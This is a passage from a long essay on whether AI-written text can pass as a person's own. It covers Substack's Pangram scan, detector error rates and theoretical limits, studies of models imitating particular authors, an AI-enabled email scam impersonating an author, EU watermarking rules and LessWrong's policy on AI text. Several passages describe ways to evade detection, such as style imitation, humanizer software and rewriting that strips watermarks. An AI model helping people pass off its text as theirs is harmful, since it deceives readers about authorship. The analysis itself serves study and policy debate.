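Whatever its drawbacks, using a model this way does not require the writer to deceive anyone about having used one. If *The Possessed Machines* had carried a notice at the top of the page from the first day, readers would have known not to judge the author by the prose, and the notice would have revealed nothing about who the author was. It could not have shown that the author had worked at an AI company. The critic asked for verification of that claim, which a journalist or another trusted person could provide by checking the employment record and vouching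 for it, without publishing the author's name.

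## Substack's scan button, and whether machine text can pass as a person's own

The readers who suspected AI was behind *The Possessed Machines* had only their own judgment to rely on. Since 21 July 2026, readers of Substack, a newsletter platform, have also been able to use a detection program. Chris Best, the company's chief executive, explained in *Against Claudefishing* (2026) that a reader can scan any post, comment, reply or short note for an estimate of how much the author wrote by hand and how much with AI assistance. The estimate comes from Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text. The scan works on texts of more than 100 words published on or after the launch date, and only the reader who requests the result sees it.

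Best's reasons come close to the character claim. He objects to a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, especially when they give their attention to something with no human thought behind it. He doesn't object to people using AI or to the quality of what they make with it. "Claudefishing" adapts "catfishing", courting people online under an invented identity. Best quotes the essayist Freddie deBoer, who turns to human-made art to find other people in it and calls being fooled about that "just a con".

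Best also concedes that Pangram can detect only whether AI helped make the text, not how much care a person took or whether the writer got the ideas from a model and put them into their own words. Writers can publish a "How I make this" statement, scan their own drafts, and remove scans they believe are mistaken. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, a Substack spokesperson says that writers can also switch detection off for a post, and that the scans do not affect which posts the platform promotes.

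*Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community* (Weinreich, 2026), a report for American public radio, describes how users disagreed about the feature. Many readers welcomed it. Mack Collier, who writes a small newsletter with AI, told his readers that without AI his posts would be fewer and less well structured, which applies the content view to his own work. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, feared that a single false accusation could ruin a writer's reputation almost permanently. The scan also can't detect ghostwriting. A newsletter that Lemee wrote for a client to sign would be labelled human, because the software checks for machine text and not whether the signer is the author. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, therefore overstated what the product does when he told CJR (2026) that "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human".

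Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter called Slow AI, liked the "How I make this" statement but thought that a score closes off conversation between writers and readers because it starts from suspicion. Centers (2026) similarly complained in *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?* that every reader becomes an investigator, with every writer a potential fraud. Letting writers switch the scan off doesn't help much, because once most honest writers leave it on, those who refuse on principle look the same as those with something to hide. In November, Dworkin (2026) told newsletter readers that "unavailable" means the writer has disabled the scan, and that there is usually only one reason to do so.

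Some people defend the scan without thinking machine prose is worse. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, holds that a masterpiece is a masterpiece whoever or whatever wrote it, but that presenting AI writing as your own is fraud. So a person can accept both the content view about what a text is worth and the character claim about what a signature means. Whether the scan can expose such fraud without harming honest writers depends on how often it is wrong.

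### How detectors work, and how often they err

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The simplest kind of detector, described in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the words in a text, and treats a high average as a sign of AI. The idea is that models use more predictable words than people do. Suppose the model gives every word of one text a probability of 1/4, and every word of another 1/16. In logarithms to base 2, the first text scores −2 and the second −4, so the detector is more likely to flag the first.

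Some people write quite predictably, though. Someone writing in a second language tends to use common words in common patterns. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran 91 essays from an English-language test through seven detectors, which on average flagged 61 percent of them as AI-written. Illingworth's worry about non-native speakers is therefore well founded, at least for detectors of that generation.

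Pangram instead uses a neural network, which its makers train on human texts and on machine texts that closely match them, so that it cannot separate the two by subject. They then look for human texts that the network wrongly flags and train it further on similar difficult cases. Because the network learns the signs of machine writing from examples, without anyone specifying them in advance, nobody can fully explain a verdict to the writer who receives it.

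Best supported the claim of high accuracy with a link to "independent research". The link leads to *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations* (Akinode, 2025), a page on Pangram's own site that summarises outside tests favourable to the company. More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026. It took 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. All the passages dated from before 2022, so they were almost certainly written without AI. Three language models then wrote two sets of new passages on matching topics, one from a prompt of a few words and the other from a prompt that included five passages by a given author and an instruction to imitate that author's style.

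| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, plain request | Machine passages missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The test found no false flags in 495 passages, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human texts would still have about a 5 percent chance of that result. Larger samples give a more precise estimate. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before machine text became common, or about one in 10,000, the same rate Spero gave 404 Media.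 Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, counted no false flags among 9,687 English texts.

All these tests rely on old writing, because only old writing is certain to be human. They therefore leave some doubt about how the detector treats what people write now. Its makers may have used some of the old texts, or others like them, as human examples in training. People who have read machine prose for years may also have started to write like it, and nobody can collect a large sample of their recent writing and be sure that no machine wrote or edited any of it.

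Low false-positive rates also apply only to clear verdicts of "AI". Detectors have a middle category for texts that look partly machine-written, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false-positive rate on university applicants' essays was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use. GPTZero's rose tenfold when its low-confidence verdicts also counted. Substack reports a proportion, so readers should trust a result of 30 percent AI much less than one of 100 percent. Short texts can also mislead detectors. In *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, Karo (2026) gave Pangram two transcripts of people speaking in meetings, one of 52 words and one of 65, and it rated both as entirely AI. One writer's test is weak evidence, but it suggests why Substack set a minimum of 100 words.

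Misses are much more common than false flags. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram advertised 99.98 percent accuracy on AI-generated text. But when models rewrote scientific abstracts written by people, Pangram rated 26.5 percent of the results as fully human in the social sciences, about a third in the physical and life sciences, and 45.2 percent in the health sciences. The rate depended heavily on which version of a model did the rewriting, so a detector can fall behind each time a new version comes out. Pangram also caught only 71 percent of machine text in languages other than English.

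Scientific prose was also the weak point in Epoch AI's test, where Pangram missed 25 of 99 scientific imitations but only one of 99 imitations of fiction. This may be because scientific conventions leave writers fewer choices that could reveal who wrote the text. Detectors also often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram. Of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged, GPTZero rated 108 as human. Of 500 that Pangram had passed, GPTZero flagged only 10. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong.

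The value of a clean scan depends on how often the detector misses machine text and how often it wrongly flags human text. In the earlier example of frank letters, where half of each group used a model, 60 letters came from honest people for every 40 from dishonest ones. Suppose readers scan every letter and set aside those the detector flags. If it catches nine in ten of the machine-written letters, 33 honest letters remain for every 13 dishonest ones, a ratio of about 2.5, not far below the ratio of 3 before anyone used a model. If it misses 45 percent, the ratio is only 1.85. False flags at a rate of one in 10,000 are too rare to change these ratios noticeably, but each one matters a great deal to the person wrongly flagged.

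General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text as well as specialised detectors. Desai and colleagues asked several models whether a person or an AI had written each text's prose, and which had come up with its ideas. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a fourteenth as much as Pangram. So anyone who receives a suspicious letter can paste it into an ordinary chatbot and expect a fairly good answer.

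The hardest prose to judge was text with a person's ideas and a model's wording, like Ben's apology. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the prose in 81 percent of such texts. Some of the errors depend on what counts as a model's wording, because the sample included texts in which a model had changed only a few words. Other texts were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a machine's 98 percent of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, did so only 30 percent of the time. Substack's scan would pass these stories, so a reader could admire the author for ideas that came from a model.

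### Experienced readers, and a limit on every detector

People with practice can also be very good at spotting machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked readers to judge 300 articles. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for their own writing was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine text or reworked it to look human. Readers who seldom used such models did hardly better than guessing. The models in that test are now old, and newer ones may be harder to spot. But the result means that anyone who calls text "undetectable" in the weak sense has to specify which readers they mean, since the same newsletter may fool most of its subscribers but none of those who write with a model every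 day.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) also proves a mathematical limit on how well any detector, human or mechanical, can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of possible texts, there is some chance that a machine's text falls in the set and some chance that a human's does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances that any set can give. It is 0 if people and machines are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

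A detector picks out a set of texts to flag. The share of machine text it catches can therefore exceed the share of human text it wrongly flags by at most TV. If it wrongly flags a share *x* of human text, it catches at most *x* + TV of machine text, and of course never more than all of it. Plotting the share caught against the share wrongly flagged, from the strictest setting to the loosest, gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve equals the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 1/2 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The area under the highest curve that the limit allows works out as

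1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. But a detector used on real people must wrongly flag very few human texts. If the limit is one in 10,000, it will catch at most 50.01 percent of machine texts.

The theorem doesn't give the value of TV, but test results set a lower bound, because TV must be at least the share of machine text caught minus the share of human text wrongly flagged. Pangram caught all of Epoch AI's plainly requested passages and flagged no human ones, so for that sort of text TV is close to 1 and the theorem's limit hardly matters. Pangram caught only 17 of the 33 scientific passages in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated an author. This suggests a TV of at least about 0.5, though 33 passages are too few for a precise estimate, and a better detector might show that TV is higher.

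Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that longer samples make detection possible again, as long as human and machine text differ at all. A standard inequality shows that, for *n* independent passages from the same source, the total variation distance between human and machine collections is at least 1 − (1 − TV²)^(*n*/2), where TV is the distance for a single passage. If TV is 0.5, the distance for 20 passages is at least 0.94, and the best possible detector has an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.97.

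This helps newsletter subscribers, who may have years of posts to examine, much more than it helps a friend who has only one apology. An apology is a small sample, and its passages are not independent, since each continues the last. The calculation also assumes that a machine wrote all of a person's text or none of it, but someone like Ben may write his own messages all year and use a model only for the difficult letter.

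People who want to avoid detection can make machine text more like human text, which lowers TV. They may edit it by hand, have other software rewrite it, or ask a model for a particular person's style, as in Epoch AI's test. Further training on one novelist's books can bring a model's text closer still. Companies sell programs for avoiding detection, and detector makers retrain their software in response. Neither side has gained a lasting advantage, so an error rate applies only to one version of a detector and one set of models.

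### Passing as a particular person

Knowing how a friend writes gives a reader an advantage over any general detector, but a smaller one than most people would expect. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie on a cruise around the world, then posed as her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists later exposed the imitation because she had used them for a different grammatical purpose. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe this case and others in which killers sent messages from their victims' phones. Such messages fooled some recipients for a time, but did not fool the experts.

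Zeng and Nini tested whether a language model could do better. They used emails from employees of the energy company Enron, text messages, and Twitter posts, written by 182 people in all. For each kind of writing, they chose a text by one author and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite it in the style of each of the others, giving it samples of that person's writing to imitate. Some prompts were a single sentence. The most elaborate had the model draft several plans, vote on them, write five versions, and vote again.

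They then tested the results with six methods of authorship verification, which compare a disputed text with a person's known writing. One method ignores nouns, verbs and other words that carry the topic, and examines how a person combines the grammatical words that remain. Each method produces a score, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A positive score means the text is more probable if the named person wrote it, a negative score means it is more probable if someone else did, and a score near zero is inconclusive.

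The imitations mostly failed. Most scores were negative for all three kinds of writing, and elaborate prompts did not consistently work better than the single sentence. Emails came closest to passing, and Twitter posts were the easiest to reject. On the Enron emails, one method was 69 percent better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations than at rejecting texts that really were by a different person. Zeng and Nini found that the model's vocabulary was too varied, which is a likely reason for the failures. People repeat the same things in the same way, so a text with fewer repetitions than its supposed author would produce stands out.

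Wang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result for ordinary rather than famous writers in *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet*. They had models imitate more than 400 people from samples of their work. The models did reasonably well with news articles and emails, where convention shapes much of the writing, and badly with blogs and forum posts. Zeng and Nini point out that Wang and colleagues used their own verification model rather than established forensic methods, which may explain why the imitated emails did better in their study.

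These results show that a skilled analyst with the right software has a good chance of catching an imitation, but they don't show that a friend does. Zeng and Nini cite research in which human readers often failed to notice a model's imitation of a known author. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it had to rewrite someone else's message. For two of the three kinds of writing, that message was a string of unrelated texts or tweets. Writing a new letter based on a folder of old ones is an easier task for a current model.

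A newer model can sometimes imitate people without seeing any samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the names of 565 Reddit accounts and the community each posted in, and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then showed the model the comments and asked who had written them. Of the 166 accounts that the model was very familiar with and could recognise from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the right user for 74, or 45 percent. It attributed none correctly for the 149 accounts that it was unfamiliar with and could not recognise. The test's weakness is that the same model wrote and judged the comments. It may have mentioned one of the user's favourite subjects and then used that to identify the user, while the user's regular readers would have noticed that the voice was wrong.

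Most people who sign machine text do not ask the model to imitate them. Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 recently published peer reviews in the same study as AI-generated. Models could identify the signed reviewer of only 1 to 4 percent of these, while Opus 5.5 could identify the reviewer of 28 percent of the rest. Less well-known researchers may use AI more, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a machine-written review usually appears to carry little of its signer's style, so a colleague who knew that style would have reason to wonder whether the signer wrote it.

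In a 2026 experiment, 81 people edited a model's drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, towards their own style. Their edits brought the texts closer to their unaided writing, as measured by software that compares style, but the texts remained closer to the model's style. Yet many participants felt that the result sounded like them. So a person can sign a letter sincerely believing that it is in their own voice when much of the voice is the program's. The reader may then get a false impression of the writer that nobody intended. The participants did choose what to keep, though, and a friend who cares mainly whether the writer meant each sentence may think that this choice matters more than the style.

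A reader who has nothing to compare can't make any of these comparisons. On 6 October 2026 the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack received an email praising a book he had written. It appeared to come from David Epstein, who has written several bestsellers. Poldrack (2026) recounts in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* that the greeting "Hi, Poldrack" seemed odd and the address was an ordinary Gmail account, but the rest made sense, and he was pleased that a prominent author liked the book. He replied in earnest, just in case. An answer came overnight, and he replied again, though by then he was fairly sure that no human was writing the emails.

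The next answer sounded so much like AI that Poldrack contacted Epstein's office. The office confirmed that Epstein had written none of the emails and that many other authors had reported similar ones. Poldrack also showed the exchange to Claude, which pointed to several things he might have noticed, though it said none of them was proof. The first email resembled the text on the back cover of the book and mentioned no passage that had struck the reader. Each reply flattered him, repeated his points one by one in the same order, asked a single question and told him there was no need for a long answer. The emails also contained nothing that only Epstein could have written.

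Poldrack had no earlier emails from Epstein to compare, and Epstein's books were little help, since a person may write quite differently in a book and in a note to a stranger. So the emails only had to sound like some courteous author, not like Epstein in particular, and for about a day they did. A question to Epstein's office, rather than anything in the prose, settled the matter. Checking with the supposed sender works against impersonation but not in Ben's case, because he did send his letter.

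### The cost of suspicion

If people expect machine text everywhere, they will accuse some writers who did not use it. In May 2026, critics accused a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether an AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. The author was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the overall prize. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was just a few months early, because the best models have since become reliable at detecting AI text. But even a reliable detector makes rare mistakes, and it will not help an accused writer whose story is one of them.

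Rare mistakes add up for people who write a lot. If a detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000 and its errors are independent, a newsletter writer who publishes three posts a week for ten years (1,560 posts) has about a 14 percent chance of at least one false flag. At the same rate, a platform that scans a million human posts should expect about 100 false flags. In practice errors probably cluster, so most writers will never be wrongly flagged, while a few with unusual writing habits will be flagged several times and will find it hardest to persuade anyone that the software is wrong.

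Older or cruder detectors wrongly flag more human writing. According to Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Turnitin, whose software many universities use, reports that it wrongly flags 0.51 percent of academic papers. Pangram puts its own rate on student essays at one in 25,000. Both figures are self-reported. A student who hands in 40 papers over a degree would have about an 18 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once at Turnitin's rate, and less than 0.2 percent at Pangram's.

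Critics also fear that the errors fall on particular groups. Straight Arrow's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* mentions a 2025 study in which some detectors more often flagged text by neurodivergent people. An article in the *Pan African Review* argued that detectors are biased against African writers, whose schooling encourages careful and correct English. Whitcomb reports that the blogger Cremieux tested this by running 150 of that journal's articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none of them. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and much more sharply in 2025 and 2026, which fits increasing use of AI much better than a lasting African style. A sample of 150 articles could miss a true error rate of up to about 2 percent, so the test rules out a bias as large as that of the 2023 detectors but not a smaller one. In a university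 teacher's check, described in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Pangram also rated all 278 student texts from before ChatGPT as human.

A false accusation is hard to answer because the writer has to prove that something did not happen. Anna could show her friend the crossed-out drafts of her apology, if she kept them, and a novelist might have a file that records every change. But a patient cheat can fake such evidence by typing out a machine's text by hand and producing drafts. A "How I make this" statement is only the writer's word, which the accusation has already put in doubt. Donath's remedy for weak signals was to punish cheats. With a detector this good, most of those punished would deserve it, but some honest writers would be punished too, and all honest writers would face questions about their work.

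In private life, just asking whether a machine wrote a message can do harm. A man who runs a friend's apology through a detector has shown that he did not believe it, and he may regret checking if the result is "human".

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act avoids some of these difficulties by putting the duty on whoever uses the machine rather than on the reader. Under Article 50, people and organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose this. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this one. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

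Under a large exception, no disclosure is required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can print a machine-written report without a label if its editor checks the report and takes responsibility for it. A Substack writer who asks a model for a column on tax policy, reads it carefully and publishes it under their own name can probably rely on the exception too, although courts haven't yet decided how much review is enough.

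The lawmakers were evidently concerned with false or careless information, which is why it matters that somebody checks the text and can be held to account for it. They did not set out to protect a reader's idea of the author, so the tax columnist can use a program's prose to look learned and fair-minded without breaking the law. The Act doesn't cover Ben's letter, both because the letter doesn't inform the public and because the duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A cover letter doesn't inform the public either, since it goes to one employer.

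Article 50 separately requires the companies that provide the models to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. The 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months to comply. For text, a company can adjust the model's word choices to form a secret pattern that readers can't see but a program with the key can find. A program checking for this pattern would catch Ben even if no reader or ordinary detector could. But the pattern is hard to detect in short texts, and thorough rewriting removes it. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote.

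## A LessWrong post written with Claude, and the forum's rule on AI text

LessWrong is a forum where people post long essays about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It began with a rule, adopted in March 2025, much like the European exception for text that someone has checked and taken responsibility for. Established users could post text they had written with a model if they had added significant value and vouched for everything in it. The guideline was at least one minute of work for every 50 words, and writers had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use AI text at all.

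That September Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, revealed that Claude Opus 4.1 had written much of his post *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000*. The post argues that AI will make the outside world more frightening for religious parents and make it much easier to shield children from it, so some communities may keep their beliefs unchanged for centuries. Shlegeris had given Claude a detailed outline, an old draft with a different structure, and an earlier article as a sample of his style. After some back and forth, he edited the result substantially by hand. He shared the chat, the outline and the old draft, and said he believed he had followed the policy. The policy's rate of a minute per 50 words comes to about 40 minutes for a post of that length.

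One reader called it a "prank" that nobody could opt out of. Shlegeris answered that he had only wanted to write faster and better. Another reader worried that machine prose could harm their own writing and thinking without their noticing, and expected to leave the forum if people kept posting it without a notice at the top. A third, who usually liked Shlegeris's posts, had downvoted this one and now blamed the AI. Shlegeris thought the argument was badly structured, said that was his own fault, and asked whether the reader had disliked the structure or the prose. The reader replied that the prose seemed too polished, like an essay written for a grade, and that some of his usual humour was missing, but added that they might be reading too much into it.

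Other readers were not bothered. One said that Shlegeris had done the hard parts and left the model the "grunt work". Another had a model rewrite posts, including this one, in a preferred style because the results were shorter and easier to read, and checked the original only before commenting. Reading this way puts the content view into practice, because it discards the original wording, whoever chose it.

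Shlegeris had opened the post with a note saying that he wrote it for a blogging fellowship, that it was an experiment in a breezier style, and that he wanted to know what readers thought of the style. Readers were therefore judging him partly on Claude's prose.

One of the forum's moderators had disliked the writing in Shlegeris's post but had not noticed that a model was involved. At about the same time, this moderator publicly criticised a popular post that a lawyer had edited with a model, complaining in part that models tend to make up people's experiences. The lawyer thought it unfair to call this "LLM writing" and asked whether Shlegeris's post would count too. The moderator replied that not noticing the AI in Shlegeris's post was a sign that Shlegeris had kept acceptable control over the prose, but admitted that a stricter rule then under consideration would probably have covered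 it. The moderator treated the posts differently because the AI was noticeable only in the lawyer's, even though, by the two writers' accounts, Claude had drafted Shlegeris's post and a model had only edited the lawyer's.

### Standing behind a claim

In early November a user called TsviBT posted *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. TsviBT argues that identical texts can deserve different responses, because how to interpret a text and how to deal with the person who published it depend on how the text was produced.

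The argument starts from the premise that people often have to take one another's word, because they can't easily check an expert's opinion, a personal story or a report of how something felt. They therefore treat what others write as assertions. According to TsviBT, someone who asserts a claim implies that they believe it and have good reason to.

They also stake their reputation on it. Readers roughly track who has been right about what, and may trust one person about mathematics and another about emotions. An author who gets something wrong can admit the mistake, but it would be cheating to ask readers not to hold it against them because a model wrote that part.

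Finally, readers can question an author. TsviBT imagines David, who thinks the group should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If David asks how they know, he may learn that both are repeating Eve's claims, so he has only one accuser. He could not learn this by asking them if each had posted a model's summary of what people say about Alice, because neither would know where the claims came from.

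Richard Moran's philosophy paper *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) examines how being told something differs from finding evidence of it, and distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives an example from Kant. A man who packs a suitcase in front of you, with no plan to leave, gives you misleading evidence that he is leaving, but he has not told you anything. If he says "I am leaving town", he invites you to believe him and becomes responsible for the truth of what he said.

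According to Moran, to tell people something is to assure them of it. The speaker freely takes responsibility for its truth and gives the listener a right to complain if it is false or if the speaker cannot back it up. A reviewer of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, explains that this gives the listener a reason to believe the speaker, because people are unlikely to expose themselves to such complaints without good grounds. Anyone who overhears has the same reason, because they also know what the speaker has risked. The account therefore also applies to forum posts, most of whose readers never speak to the author.

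Moran also distinguishes two kinds of sincerity: believing what you say, and having the justification you imply you have. Someone who reads a model's paragraph and agrees with it is sincere in the first way, but may not be in the second, because they did not work out the reasons for the claims and may not know them.

TsviBT uses "testimony" more broadly than Moran. In TsviBT's view, authors should stand behind their particular claims and also let readers see how they think, including the "missing teeth and rough edges". TsviBT would rather read someone's clumsy attempt at a new idea than a smooth summary of familiar ones. According to the character claim, writing provides something close to this broader testimony.

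Much ordinary talk meets neither standard. Moran's reviewer points out that small children tell people where their toys are without taking on any duty to justify what they say, and a commenter on LessWrong thought humans are terrible at testimony too. TsviBT is describing how people ought to write on a forum for careful argument, and many human posts fall short of that.

### Whether a model's text is nobody's or somebody else's

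TsviBT gives a strong and a weak reason why a person should not post a model's text as their own testimony. The strong reason is that no mind produced the text, so a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The weak reason is that, even if models do have minds, the text does not come from the mind of the person who signs it.

Philosophers disagree about the strong reason. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the idea that models make "quasi-assertions". Defenders of this idea can accept that real assertion requires intentions, which a model may lack. They maintain that when all goes well, a model's statements pass on information in basically the same way as a person's. For example, passengers learn just as much about a gate change when a computer announces it over the loudspeaker as when an airport employee does. *Grounding Without Corrective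 Control* (2026) takes the view, closer to TsviBT's, that models inherit the products of human testimony from their training text but not a witness's standing, because they do not assume responsibility in the conversation.

Some of TsviBT's readers objected that models already investigate questions, since they look things up and correct themselves during a task. TsviBT replied that the investigations that matter are those that lead to new concepts. The essay limits its claim to models as of 2025, and the claim has become harder to defend as models have improved.

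The forum's moderators could justify their new rule without settling this question. The moderator who announced it in March 2026 was unsure about the strong reason but thought it "merely sufficient that someone else produced the text". Suppose Ben signs a forum post that his sister wrote. If a reader asks why he is so confident about the claim in the third paragraph, he may have no answer, or may realise that he isn't confident about it at all. His sister may be brilliant and honest, but that doesn't help a reader who doesn't know she wrote it. The same would be true if a model with a mind had written the post. The announcement makes a similar point about plagiarism, which steals credit but also misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes.

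The weak reason supports labelling a model's text but not banning it. If the problem is that readers attribute the words to the wrong author, naming the right one should solve it. One commenter wanted to give models their own accounts, so that they could gain or lose reputation like other users.

### A number, a memory and a blog post

The testimony argument does not apply to every text. One of the commenter's two imagined posts, described earlier, was a number that refutes the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Readers can check such a number without trusting anyone. Among negative numbers, the procedure leads from −5 to −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5, and anyone can repeat those steps. If somebody posted a positive number that returned to itself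 without passing through 1, a computer could check it in the same way, and the conjecture would be false no matter who had found the number.

But someone who took the number from a model and claimed to have found it unaided would still be misrepresenting themselves. Readers would credit them with mathematical talent and might offer them a job. If the truth came out, the result would remain correct, but the poster would lose their reputation.

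The commenter's other post was a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of atrocities. Readers cannot check the accounts from the text, and the person who posted them did not witness the events. He can vouch only that he interviewed the men and faithfully reported what they said. If a model composed the accounts, his agreeing with every word does not make up for that.

Many posts, including Shlegeris's, mix argument with personal statements. The commenter picked out two such statements from his post. Shlegeris says that he spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager, which was basically great for him, and that many people he knows are more optimistic than he is. If Claude had made these up, readers would have had invented evidence about a real person. The commenter then checked the draft from before Claude was involved and found both statements there, word for word.

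Another reader concluded that the dispute was less about machines than about lying, which is wrong whether or not a machine is involved. Lying explains what is wrong with invented memories, but not what is wrong with Ben's apology, in which every statement is true, or with an argument that the signer accepts but could not have produced or defended.

Also in September 2025, Samoilov argued in the essay *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing* that readers should judge an idea on its merits, whether or not AI helped produce it. One reader replied that people would find it obnoxious if someone else were ghostwriting half of his comments. In response, Samoilov distinguished reading to judge the author (evaluative) from reading to learn an idea (expository), and admitted considering only expository reading, although people mostly read blog posts evaluatively. The same reader added that a writer can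 use AI to find a good analogy without using its wording, and that readers who notice machine prose cannot tell an innocent translation from something the author pasted in without reading it carefully.

These two kinds of reading are hard to separate when a text is long or difficult, because readers must decide whether to spend an hour on it before they know whether it is any good. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes this argument in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. If an expert chose the words, he says, readers have "evidence about evidence", a reason to think the argument deserves attention before they have examined it. One commenter had noticed the same thing when reading passages by Claude. The commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense in the end,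 but lacked that confidence with Claude's passages and so had less reason to make the effort.

Others on Daily Nous disagreed. One argued that a paper in a leading journal has passed expert review, so it matters much less whether a human wrote it. Another asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading just because an AI had found it. These are good objections when a text has been refereed or contains a proof that readers can check. Neither is usually true of a stranger's forum post, so even readers who care only about its ideas have some reason to care who wrote it.

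### The rule of March 2026

The new rule defines "LLM output" by who produced the wording. The term covers text written by a model, even if a person then edited it, and text written by a person that a model has substantially revised. Shlegeris's post seems to qualify, despite all his editing. The term does not cover code, a person's text with light edits from a model, or a person's own account of facts and arguments found with a model's help. Text that borrows whole phrases from a model counts as LLM output, but writers may adopt a useful term from one.

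Heavy editing counts because models often add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and authors tend to miss the changes when rereading. If a model changes "the policy failed" to "the policy arguably fell short", the author is now making a weaker claim. One moderator worried mainly about something else: people who post a text imply that each statement in it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, but those who paste in a model's text may not have considered whether that is true.

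Writers have to put LLM output either in a labelled block, which gives the model's name at the top and uses a different typeface, or in a collapsible section. Software scores the rest of the post for signs of AI writing, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. This check used to apply only to new users, but the moderators extended it to established users and lowered the threshold.

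The announcement included a block in which Claude Opus 4.6 described the new features, and several readers had trouble telling which text was Claude's. One thought only a single sentence was. Another almost complained that the announcement broke its own rule by not marking Claude's text. The moderators had deliberately kept the blocks discreet so that they wouldn't put writers off using them, while curious readers could still find out who wrote what. But readers who overlook the label will attribute Claude's words to the person who signed the post, which is the mistake labels are supposed to prevent.

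A label on the wording also gives no warning about the research behind it. A commenter mentioned an earlier post about solar storms, which its author had researched with AI and the moderators had promoted. A reader had since shown it to an expert, and reported that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong". A moderator accepted that the post probably contained too many errors, but thought that its main thesis was sound and that most complaints about the use of AI missed the point. Whether or not AI caused the errors, the rule would have allowed the author to present the same mistaken claims in their own words without a label.

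### Dictated drafts, honest labels and upvotes

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, asks it to preserve his voice, and then edits the result. He thought the rule would have required him to label four of his popular posts as machine text, and that readers would then have taken them for "slop" (careless AI writing). He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The moderators reassured him that they saw transcription as a different matter, that his posts did not look like machine text to them, and that all four had scored 0.0 on their detector.

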